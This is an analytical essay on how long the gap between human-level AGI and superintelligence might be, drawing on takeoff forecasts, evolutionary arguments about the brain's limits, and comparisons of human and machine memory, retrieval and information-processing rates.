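# How soon superintelligence would follow human-level AGI, and whether the human brain is a good yardstick for it

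## The claim, its terms and the structure of the argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is an AI that matches capable people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is an AI far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Takeoff usually means the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. Many forecasters think superintelligence would follow the first AGI within months or a few years. Others expect decades, and some doubt that anything like a takeoff would happen. The calendar time between the first AGI and the first superintelligence ("the interval") is roughly the time available to prepare for superintelligence.

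Part of the case for a short interval comes from biology. Natural selection shaped the human brain for survival under tight biological limits, so the best human thinkers may be far from the best possible. But the same history makes human performance an awkward yardstick. People are weak at some cognitive tasks, such as information retrieval (finding a stored item, such as a fact or document, from a cue), and machines overtook them at these long ago. An AI that had just caught up with people at their strongest subjects would already be far ahead at others, so it would be hard to say when it reached "human level".

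### Good's argument

The classic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He gave the version that writers still quote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). There he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

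Good's argument starts with a machine already far beyond the cleverest person, which is superintelligence by the definition above, so the explosion it describes comes after the interval between human-level AGI and superintelligence has ended. Good only guessed at the step from human level to ultraintelligence. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if people could build such a machine, they could fairly probably build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". He did not derive the figure. His argument also doesn't fix any duration, because each machine could be better than its predecessor and still take twenty years to build.

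In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives explicit timescales. He distinguishes AI at least as intelligent as an average person, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person (AI+), and superintelligence (AI++), which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that human-level AI will come before long, AI+ soon after it, and AI++ soon after AI+. He qualifies each with "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of motivation, or active prevention. By "soon after" he means within decades. He thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable, but he does not commit the argument to it. One of the most careful defences of Good's idea therefore allows decades for each of the two steps after human-level AI, a much weaker claim than that of today's forecasters who expect a fast transition.

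### Where the clock starts and stops

Much of the disagreement about how soon superintelligence would follow AGI comes from people choosing different start and end points. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) start from an AI with the ability of a median person on most cognitive tasks. They set the end point very late, at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time. An AI at expert level across a broad set of tasks falls between these two points, and they concede that it would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

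The length of the interval depends heavily on the definitions, as a hypothetical timeline shows. Suppose AI reaches the median person's level in 2027, matches the best experts in every field in 2029, clearly beats them in 2030, and outdoes whole research fields in 2034. The interval is seven years on the DeepMind definitions, but one year if it runs from matching the best experts to clearly beating them.

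Others start the clock before AGI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario named AI 2027, and as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, describe it, the takeoff there runs from full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. The group has since defined several milestones along the way:

- Automated Coder, in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, is an AI for which the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.
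- Superhuman AI Researcher, in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, is roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI, in the same update, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

None of these is quite AGI as defined above. An AI could meet the coding milestone and still be very bad at negotiating, for example, so a takeoff measured from that milestone includes some time before AGI. The expert-dominating milestone is somewhat higher than AGI, so a takeoff measured from it is shorter.

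A loose definition of AGI has the opposite effect. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to have a mild version in mind. That brings forward their date for AGI but not for radical superintelligence, so they appear to expect a longer takeoff than they really do. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, define AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. They find that even when everyone uses the same definition, people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

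### Fast, sudden and visible

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, reports that he concluded a fast or moderate takeoff looks likely and a slow one remains possible. Usage has since changed, so a forecaster's "slow takeoff" is now unclear without a timescale. In the view Cotra labels "fast", AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, and even in the one she labels "slow", the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Both would be moderate in Bostrom's scheme.

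The speed of AI progress is also separate from its continuity, and AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, mentions debates about both. A quantity that grows tenfold every year grows a thousandfold in three years without a sudden jump, and a sudden jump in ability could be followed by a long plateau. Smooth progress so far is therefore weak evidence against a short interval between human-level AGI and superintelligence.

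AI could also become more capable without promptly changing the economy. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI very soon but expect AI to change the physical world only much later. She proposes measuring that physical change by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make per calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On the fast view, physical technology barely changes while the software improves, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also requires physically automating everything that goes into making AI, so people outside the AI companies would see signs of it earlier.

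The RAND report likewise distinguishes technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. It cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are 69 years apart, although the two events sound similar. Wording may explain some of the gap but not all of it, since Sarma and colleagues note that framing alone can move answers by ten to fifteen years.

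As of December 2026, AI models are superhuman in many respects but still not general enough to count as AGI, according to Genewein and colleagues. AI systems have proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. They have also put forward a proof, written for the proof checker Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups, and translated a codebase of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. The evaluation group METR recently estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI. In response, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Shane Legg, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis use the phrase "As we near AGI" in their introduction to the DeepMind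 Institute. An essay published there, *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), describes the study of what lies beyond AGI as shifting from speculation to empirical research. Many sceptics remain, as Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a round-up of forecasts that have moved earlier.

### Distance and pace

The interval is a length of time, and like the length of a journey it depends on two quantities:

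interval = distance from AGI to superintelligence ÷ average pace of progress

The claim needs a unit of measurement. One candidate is effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows about tenfold a year. Each year, computation per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, investment about 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold. They round the product, 11.25, down to ten and warn that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

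Suppose that superintelligence needs a thousand times the effective compute of the first AGI. At the present pace of tenfold a year, the interval is three years. If AI's help doubles the pace, so that effective compute grows a hundredfold a year, the interval is eighteen months. If superintelligence instead needs a trillion times as much, the interval is twelve years at the present pace and six at double. These multiples are made up, and nobody knows the real one. A forecaster who correctly predicts the acceleration could therefore still be badly wrong about the interval.

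Bostrom uses a closely related formula, in which the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Greater difficulty therefore slows the rate of improvement. If progress is measured in effective compute instead, greater difficulty increases the amount of compute needed. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the step before, tenfold growth in effective compute a year produces one step a year. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, the same growth raises ability tenfold a year. Either method works, but it is easy to count the same difficulty twice or leave it out.

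Claims about the brain are relevant to how far superintelligence is from human-level AGI and whether there is a limit just above human ability, while claims about AI doing AI research are relevant to how fast AI would cover that distance. Public arguments often confuse the two, for example by citing the slowness of neurons as evidence that superintelligence will arrive by a particular date.

### The premises of the fast view

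Taken apart, the view that superintelligence would come within months or a few years of AGI rests on four claims:

1. There is room above human level.
2. The distance from AGI to superintelligence is short for an engineer.
3. Progress speeds up as AI takes over the work of improving AI.
4. Nothing blocks progress on the way.

Anyone who expects superintelligence must assume that intelligence can rise that far above the human level and that progress won't stop first. The shorter the distance from human-level AGI to superintelligence, the less progress has to accelerate for superintelligence to arrive soon. If the distance is a factor of a thousand in effective compute, today's pace of tenfold growth a year would cover it in three years. If it is a factor of a trillion, anyone who predicts superintelligence within a year must expect progress to average twelve times today's pace.

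The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the hypothesis that the intelligence of artificial agents will grow at a rapidly accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Doubts about sustained acceleration count heavily against that hypothesis, but much less against the view that superintelligence is only a few years of ordinary progress away.

The case for a short distance between human-level AI and superintelligence usually rests on how narrow the range from weak human performers to the best looks. AISafety.info points out that in chess and Go only years separated AI that matched the best players from AI that was far stronger. Good's "double the cost" was also a guess about this distance. Bostrom added that a human-level AI might make some gains easily, by reading the whole internet or running on much more hardware. *Superintelligence 6* expresses doubt,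 arguing that any project that reached human level would already have used up such easy gains. Today's models support that objection, since they have already memorised large parts of the internet and are not yet AGI.

The claim that progress speeds up depends on AI doing a large share of the relevant work. *Superintelligence 6* gives the hypothetical example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use when its own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. Google would save 0.05% of its working time and make its next improvement slightly sooner, but this feedback is far too weak to matter. It does matter once the system's own work drives most of its further improvement, a point Bostrom calls crossover.

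The argument from the brain supports the claim that intelligence above human level is possible. If evolution did not need to produce the best possible thinker, and stopped at one that was good enough and did not need too much food, then human ability is a poor estimate of the upper limit. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human processing is even close to the physical limits, and Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI would plateau near human intelligence, at least once many copies work together. But we cannot infer from the possibility of better minds how much computation or research it would take to build one, how fast AI could do that research, or whether chips, data or governments would delay it, so a forecaster could accept this argument and still expect fifty years to pass between human-level AGI and superintelligence.

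## Why evolution need not have produced the best possible thinker

The argument that intelligence could exceed the human level starts from how the brain evolved. Natural selection favours genes whose carriers leave more descendants, so good reasoning spreads only as far as it helps with that. An early human who could prove theorems but needed twice as much food would probably have left fewer children than a less intelligent neighbour.

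Selection also proceeds by small changes to existing bodies, and a change that does harm when it first appears tends to die out, even if it might have led to something better later. A species can therefore get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse although some large change would make it better. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on improving human biology, gives the appendix as an example. Before surgery existed, people would probably have been better off without one, since it easily becomes infected and the infection could kill them. But a smaller appendix is more prone to infection than a large one, so each step towards losing it would have done harm. An engineer could plan the whole change and make it all at once.

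Selection is also slow. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, a recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. Writing is only about 5,500 years old, so selection has had little time to adapt the brain to it.

The rest of the body also limited how the brain could evolve. A baby's head had to pass through a birth canal that upright walking kept narrow, and the adult brain takes about a fifth of the body's energy. According to *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, animals cannot cut the brain's energy supply when they starve, so a species can only sustain a brain that it can feed in bad seasons. Neurons are slower than electronics, and it is very unlikely that any series of mutations could have replaced them with silicon. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a popular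 essay on AI, cites slow neurons and the birth canal in calling human intelligence a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker" rather than a natural plateau.

In a passage from *Superintelligence*, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*, Bostrom suggests that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that they filled this niche because they got there first. Evolution changes brains over hundreds of thousands of years, while a civilisation transforms itself within thousands. If a lineage is slowly getting cleverer, it will start a civilisation soon after it reaches the minimum intelligence required, and its members will still be close to that minimum when they begin to study intelligence. The brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size over 2.5 million years. At that average rate, they would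 have grown by about a quarter of one percent since the invention of writing.

This argument is a decent reason to think that people are near the bottom of the range of minds that could build a civilisation, but it is not evidence of how far the range extends above them. It also assumes that a lack of intelligence held civilisation back, which is doubtful because humans lived as hunter-gatherers for about 200,000 years before anyone farmed or wrote.

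### The evolutionary optimality challenge

One might reply that evolution has built things no engineer can match, including brains, so it is rash to assume people can do better. Bostrom and Sandberg take this reply seriously. In their paper on drugs and genetic changes that would improve healthy people, they propose asking of each one, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. If a pill safely improved everyone's memory, for example, it would be odd that the body doesn't already make the substance, and anyone who proposes the pill should be able to explain why it doesn't. Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of explanation that would be adequate.

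One reason is that the tradeoffs have changed. If a baby's brain grew slightly faster in the womb, or for slightly longer after birth, the child might end up cleverer, but in the past the mother might not have found enough food or might have died in labour. Food is now plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can perform caesarean sections, so the same change might now be worthwhile. The demands on the brain have also changed. A hunter-gatherer needed to notice a predator at the edge of vision and seems to have had little reason to count beyond five or ten, while an accountant needs to concentrate on a spreadsheet. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, suggest that fairly minor neurological changes might greatly improve people's mathematics and literacy, because there has been so little selection for either. They think such changes might be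 worthwhile even if they left less of the cortex for processing smells or navigating by landmarks.

Another explanation is that people want things that selection does not favour. Bostrom and Sandberg's cognitive example is mathematical ability. Someone might want more of it for a career, or because mathematics is beautiful, even if it led to fewer children. But they add that anyone proposing such a change must be able to name a plausible way it would reduce fitness. If nobody can, the change probably has an effect that nobody has understood, possibly a serious medical one. Stimulants that let people sleep less run into a related problem. If sleep only saved energy, well-fed people could do with less of it, but sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly.

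The remaining explanation is that evolution could not reach the better design, or has not had time to. For example, a high-performance silicon chip that assists the brain might have been very useful to a hunter-gatherer, but cells build with proteins in water and are very unlikely to have produced one. Evolution can also get stuck at a local optimum, such as the one that preserves the appendix, and some useful mutations have not yet spread.

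Bostrom and Sandberg were writing about people, but the challenge is easy to extend to AI. If much better thinkers are possible, why did none evolve? All three explanations apply. A data centre can draw far more power than a forager could get from food, and its size isn't limited by the birth canal. Developers choose models for writing good code or proving theorems, whether or not those skills would have led to more children. Evolution could not have produced computer chips. Hidden side effects are also much less of a worry, since an AI developer is not altering an organism whose other organs might fail.

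The difference between evolution's goals and ours explains less about the limits of general intelligence than about the limits of mathematical ability. Bostrom and Sandberg think that general cognitive ability may well have helped people to survive, so selection probably did increase it. The reason it stopped where it did has to be either drawbacks, such as a greater need for food and more difficult childbirth, or limits on what evolution could build. They also warn that evolution has often achieved with primitive means what people cannot do with the latest technology. In the 2021 version, Bostrom and colleagues note that expecting to beat evolution becomes more reasonable as technology advances. This is surely right, but it doesn't settle how advanced the technology has to be.

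### Evidence of headroom

The neuroscientist Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, found little sign that the human brain depended on some rare biological invention. Such an invention might have suggested that the brain was also near the best possible. She describes the human brain as a linearly scaled-up primate brain, roughly what one would get by enlarging another primate's brain and adding neurons in proportion. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, gives weights of about 1,350 grams for a human brain and 420 grams for a chimpanzee's, a ratio of 3.2. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 86 billion neurons for humans and 28 billion for chimpanzees, a ratio of 3.1.

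*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the share of the brain's neurons found in the cortex, the folded outer layer where much of our thinking takes place, is also about what one would expect for a primate, and is not even the highest among primates. Only the total number of neurons stands out. The paper suggests that human ancestors may have overcome an energy limit that still constrains the other great apes. If so, an ape's brain size depends a good deal on its diet, and there is no reason to think that the human diet happened to allow the best possible brain.

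The well-known figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from four men's brains, and that another team using the same technique on five women's brains got an average of 67 billion. Given such small samples, he thinks the true average could be between 61 and 99 billion. Even 61 billion is about twice the estimate for chimpanzees, so the conclusion probably still holds, although the counts for apes may have similar problems.

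Having many neurons is not enough for human-level intelligence. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, about three times the human figure. But 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. The elephant's cortex has fewer than 6 billion, compared with very roughly 18 billion in a human's. Scaling up the brain can therefore explain human intelligence only if it adds neurons in the right parts.

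The growth from ape-sized to human-sized brains was also quick by evolutionary standards. Hofman dates its start to about 2.5 million years ago, probably in an upright ape whose brain was about as large as a modern chimpanzee's. At 25 years per generation, that is about 100,000 generations, while nervous systems have existed for more than 500 million years. Bostrom and Sandberg infer that fairly simple genetic mechanisms must control the brain's size. It would be strange if brains had grown so easily from ape to human size and then stopped at a fundamental limit. Larger brains need more food, make childbirth harder and require longer childhoods, and these growing burdens would explain the stop just as well.

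Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, estimates how much more intelligent people could be within the limits of human biology. He attributes the normal differences in intelligence between people to about 10,000 genetic variants. Most are fairly rare and slightly harmful, each has a tiny effect, and the effects approximately add up. In his example, an average person carries 1,000 of the harmful variants, and someone three standard deviations above average (cleverer than about 99.9% of people) carries 900. Nobody has ever carried close to none, because the odds of that happening by chance are negligible. Hsu calculates that a person with essentially all the favourable versions would be about 100 standard deviations above average. He puts the mathematician John von Neumann, whose colleagues thought him quicker than Einstein, at perhaps six.

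Hsu's figure of 100 standard deviations is too high even on his own assumptions, because he leaves out how rare the harmful variants are. If carrying 100 fewer of them adds three standard deviations, as in his illustration, then carrying 1,000 fewer adds about 30. That would still be far beyond anyone who has lived.

Hsu supports the idea with examples from farming. Breeders have selected maize for its oil content for more than 100 generations, and the gap between the high-oil and low-oil strains is now about 32 times the original standard deviation. Farm chickens lay almost one egg a day, compared with about one a month for wild chickens. Breeders can clearly push a trait far outside its natural range by combining existing variants. But farmers feed and protect their chickens, and laying eggs is much simpler than thinking.

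The estimate is not very reliable. Hsu calls his notes informal and relies on unpublished results. He was looking for a difference of about 40 variants per standard deviation in data whose noise, by his own account, was 50 to 100 variants. He argues that the number of relevant variants is unlikely to be much more than 10,000, since a larger number would have produced a difference visible above the noise, but this is a weak basis for a precise figure. The estimate also extrapolates linearly over a very long range. Even if effects add up neatly among people who carry 900 to 1,100 harmful variants, they might combine quite differently in someone who carries none.

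Some of the variants may not be harmful overall, either. *A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits* (2017) models variants that each affect many traits, under selection that keeps traits near an intermediate value. A variant that slightly lowers intelligence might then be useful elsewhere in the body, and removing thousands at once could do damage that no intelligence test would detect. Standard deviations also measure how people differ, and nobody knows what a mind 30 standard deviations above average could do. Still, it seems close to certain that no person has yet had the best possible combination of existing human genes.

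### Objections from optimisation, size and culture

AI may fall short of the brain for a long time in perception, movement and the ability to learn from a few examples. Animals have needed these abilities for most of the hundreds of millions of years that selection has been refining the brain's basic design. The human genome holds a few billion bits of information, and today's AI models almost certainly embody far fewer carefully tested design choices. This argument is weaker for abstract reasoning, because evolution had little opportunity to refine whatever distinguishes human thinking from an ape's. Bostrom and Sandberg cite an estimate that selection can add only a few bits to the genome per generation. Over the 100,000 generations since the brain began to expand, that comes to a few hundred thousand bits, which had to cover changes to the whole body.

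The objection bears more on when AGI will arrive than on how soon superintelligence would follow. An AGI by definition matches what the brain can do. If engineers built it with a cruder design than the brain's and a great deal of hardware, they could also improve it by adding the refinements that evolution found.

Hofman's objection is that larger brains run into diminishing returns. If every processing unit in a brain had a connection to every other, the number of connections would be

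C = U(U − 1)

where U is the number of units. A brain with ten times as many units would need roughly a hundred times as many connections. Real brains avoid this by connecting each unit to only a small share of the others, but the wiring still grows faster than the rest. White matter, which contains the long-range connections, takes up 9% of the brain of a pygmy marmoset (a tiny monkey) and about 35% of a human's. Hofman's model predicts that it would take up about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres. Signals would also have further to travel. In the model, the space left for structures outside the cortex peaks at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the volume of a modern brain. Hofman takes this to be the point of maximum processing capacity, beyond which a larger brain would be less efficient. He also cites a calculation by Cochrane and colleagues that puts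 the best size at about twice today's, and the human brain's present processing ability only 20 to 30% below the maximum.

If these models are right, people are much closer to the limit for a primate brain than one might expect from Bostrom's remark about the stupidest possible species. It is hard to know how far to trust them, because Hofman infers the brain's processing power from the relative volumes of its parts. He also assumes "constant design", whereas AI developers can change the design. Chips have to exchange data too, but signals travel so much faster in electronics than in nerve fibres that wiring should become a serious problem only at a much larger size. There are also ways to improve a brain other than making it larger. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability in humans, so size accounts for only about a tenth of the variation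 in ability.

Hofman also doubts the popular view that the birth canal and the food supply set the limit on brain size. He thinks it unlikely that the pelvis does, and he cites an analysis in which heat and metabolism alone would not stop the brain from growing until it was at least ten times its present size. I think this conflicts less with the research on energy than it seems to.

Hofman asks what kind of brain a body could evolve to support, and he acknowledges that larger brains have come with slower growth and slower reproduction. Even if a species could physically grow a bigger brain, doing so might leave it with fewer offspring overall.

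*Limits to Learning*, an online essay that draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, raises a different objection. It argues that people outdid other animals because they copy one another so well, which lets each generation start from what earlier ones learned. Hardly anyone would invent counting alone. Europeans used Roman numerals for over a thousand years, although they were no less intelligent than their descendants who abandoned the system. Arctic explorers starved because they lacked the Inuit's knowledge of how to build igloos and hunt the local animals. The essay even calls the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans "small to none". It agrees with Bostrom that humans were simply first, but by this it means the first species to accumulate culture successfully.

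Test scores support part of this. Hsu reports that raw scores on intelligence tests have risen by as much as 30 points, or two standard deviations, over about a century. Genes cannot have changed that fast, and he points instead to better schooling and living conditions.

The claim about chimpanzees is too strong, though. According to the same essay, human brains grew larger and adapted to absorbing culture quickly, and an animal that learns much more from the same lesson is more intelligent in an important sense. Culture and brain size may well have grown together. In the simulations of *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, brains expand when individuals face more environmental challenges, such as foraging alone, and when further learning stays useful. Accumulated culture is one thing that could keep it useful, because there is always more to learn.

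Henrich's view weakens the inference from apes to superintelligence. If culture accounts for most of the gap between what chimpanzees and humans achieve, then tripling the number of neurons did not produce science by itself, and the gap is a poor guide to what more raw ability would do. But his view does not support a ceiling at human level. If people's abilities depend so heavily on what they have absorbed, human level itself rises as culture accumulates, and an AI that has learned from a large part of the world's writing starts with more of that culture than any person could take in. *Limits to Learning* is more persuasive about pace. Go programs can generate unlimited practice games for themselves, but knowledge about most of the world has to come from trial and error in it, which takes time.

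Of these objections, only Hofman's implies a limit anywhere near human ability, and his limit applies to brains made of neurons, so there is no good reason to expect AI to stop improving at human level just because people did. We can learn very little from the history of the brain about how hard it would be to go further. Even if Hsu is right that existing human genes could produce someone far cleverer than von Neumann, breeding such a person could take thousands of years. Maize breeders have taken more than 100 generations to get as far as they have, and 100 human generations would take about 2,500 years.

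## How brains compare with machines in retrieval, memory, speed, energy and learning

Machines beat people most clearly at information retrieval. Suppose a law firm has 10 million documents of 500 words each, and someone wants every document that mentions both a lawyer and a park. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 38 years to read all 5 billion words, while a search engine finds the documents in under a second.

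A computer can do this because it has already gone through every document once and built an index, which lists, for each word, the ID numbers of the documents that contain it. If 20,000 documents contain "lawyer" and 30,000 contain "park", the computer compares the two sorted lists and returns the ID numbers that appear in both, without opening the other documents. A simple index would miss a document about an attorney in some gardens, so many newer search engines also convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for texts with similar numbers.

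### How people recall things

People also use cues to retrieve memories. The psychologist Anderson compares human memory with a library's retrieval system in *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*. For a memory of seeing the baseball player Willie Stargell hit a home run, the index terms might be his name, the stadium and "home run", and hearing any of these might bring the memory back.

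Human recall gets worse when many memories share a cue. In some experiments, people learn sentences such as "The lawyer is in the park" and later have to recognise them. The more facts they have learned about the lawyer, the longer they take to recognise any one of them, which psychologists call the fan effect. Similar memories also cause mistakes. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember lists of words and then tested them on a word chosen at random. They made more errors with longer lists, mostly by giving another word from the same list, and very rarely gave a word that wasn't on it. They still knew which words they had seen but mixed them up with each other. Adding a document to a computer's index never makes the computer confuse two others.

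Anderson thinks human memory is better designed than its reputation suggests. A cue seldom settles which memory someone needs, so the best any system can do is to try memories in order of how likely each is to be useful. It should stop when

p × C_R < (1 − p) × C_P

where p is the probability that the next memory is the right one, C_R is the cost of missing a memory that would have helped, and C_P is the cost of bringing up a useless one. If a miss costs nine times as much as a useless memory, the search should stop once p falls below one in ten. Anderson estimates p partly from how often and how recently the person has used the memory, with a model that another researcher had built to predict library loans. The result closely matches how people learn and forget. It also explains the fan effect, because someone who knows ten facts about the lawyer has only about a one in ten chance of needing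 any particular one.

This is a good explanation of why people forget, but it assumes that searching memory takes significant time or effort. A computer that can check 50,000 entries in a few thousandths of a second would gain little from deleting any of them.

People can use search engines too, so machines' superiority at retrieval has not made them superior in general. But a person still has to read the results, and can read about 30 of those 500-word documents in an hour. An AI can read thousands in the same time, then search again using what it has learned.

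### Working memory and long-term memory

Working memory holds what someone is thinking about, such as the intermediate steps of a sum. Its contents last about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that it holds about seven items, but people can remember more by grouping items. For example, the twelve letters FBICIANASAUN are easier to remember as FBI, CIA, NASA and UN.

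Nelson Cowan's review *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) concentrates on experiments in which people could not group or rehearse the items. It concludes that the limit of short-term memory averages about four chunks, where a chunk is anything the person already treats as a unit. Chen and Cowan later tested this with pairs of words that people had learned to associate. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that when the experimenters prevented silent rehearsal, people recalled about three chunks, whether each was a single word or a pair.

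The nearest equivalent in a language model is its context window, the text it can take in at once. Leading models accept about a million tokens (words or pieces of words), the length of several long novels. This comparison overstates the models' abilities, because text in a context window is more like an open book than a thought held in mind, and models sometimes overlook or mix up details in a long text. Still, a model can draw on any part of the text for each word it writes, while a person can only read a book one line at a time.

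The best-known estimate of long-term memory comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who in 1986 analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. The experimenters tested what people remembered minutes or days later, often with multiple-choice questions that even a vague memory would help to answer. Often they also tested people who had never seen the material, to measure how many answers could be guessed. Landauer converted the difference in scores into bits (one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely) and divided by the time spent studying. The result was close to two bits a second for every kind of material, which adds up over a lifetime to somewhat more than a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

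Merkle thinks the estimate is probably right only to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, report that Landauer's other methods also gave about a billion bits, although another researcher published a detailed critique. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an adult has learned about 12.5 million bits about English. Nearly all of these bits are for word meanings, on the rough assumption that each of 40,000 words and idioms takes 300 bits. Grammar accounts for fewer than a thousand bits.

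Language models can store far more than Landauer's estimate for a person. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which a model can only reproduce by memorising it, and found that they could store about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable number in the model). At that rate GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, could hold about 630 billion bits, several hundred times Landauer's figure.

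But language models don't recall facts as reliably as an index. They reconstruct an answer from a cue, much as people do, and can produce a plausible falsehood where an index would return nothing. OpenAI's SimpleQA test (2024) asks short factual questions, such as who won a particular award in a particular year. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, got about 38% right and nearly all the rest wrong, since it hardly ever declined to answer. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that a larger model, GPT-4.5, got about 63% right and 37% wrong. OpenAI had chosen questions that earlier models tended to get wrong, so models make fewer mistakes in ordinary use, and few people could answer many of these questions from memory. A model can also use a search engine, which makes it as accurate as an index for anything it looks up.

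### Ten bits a second

In 1952 the psychologist W. E. Hick found that people's reaction times rise in proportion to the logarithm of the number of options. As *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* explains, this implies that people process information at a constant rate in such tasks. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected similar measurements from many activities and concluded that people take in and act on information at only about 10 bits a second.

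A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or two a second. A word has about five characters, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the rate is

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement, to check whether slow fingers explain the low rates. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and a recent record holder studied his for 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. The record holder for memorising strings of ones and zeros learned 1,467 digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits a second.

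Ten bits a second is a rough figure, as the measurements Zheng and Meister list range from about 5 for memorising digits to 28–45 for reading and 30–50 for recognising objects. *The restless brain* separately estimates the bandwidth of conscious awareness at 100 bits a second or less. All of these rates are far below what the senses take in. Zheng and Meister calculate that the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

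The rate counts only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that a typist's choice of key counts as information because it changes the text, but how hard they press does not. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals that keep people upright as they stand and walk, but he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

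By the same calculation, a language model that writes 100 words a second, as some commercial services can, produces about 500 bits a second. But the calculation measures how fast someone takes in or gives out information, not how much they think. A chess player who chooses between 32 legal moves produces five bits, whether the choice takes a second or an hour. Ten bits a second is therefore only weak evidence that people's thinking is shallow, though it is good evidence that they read, write and speak slowly.

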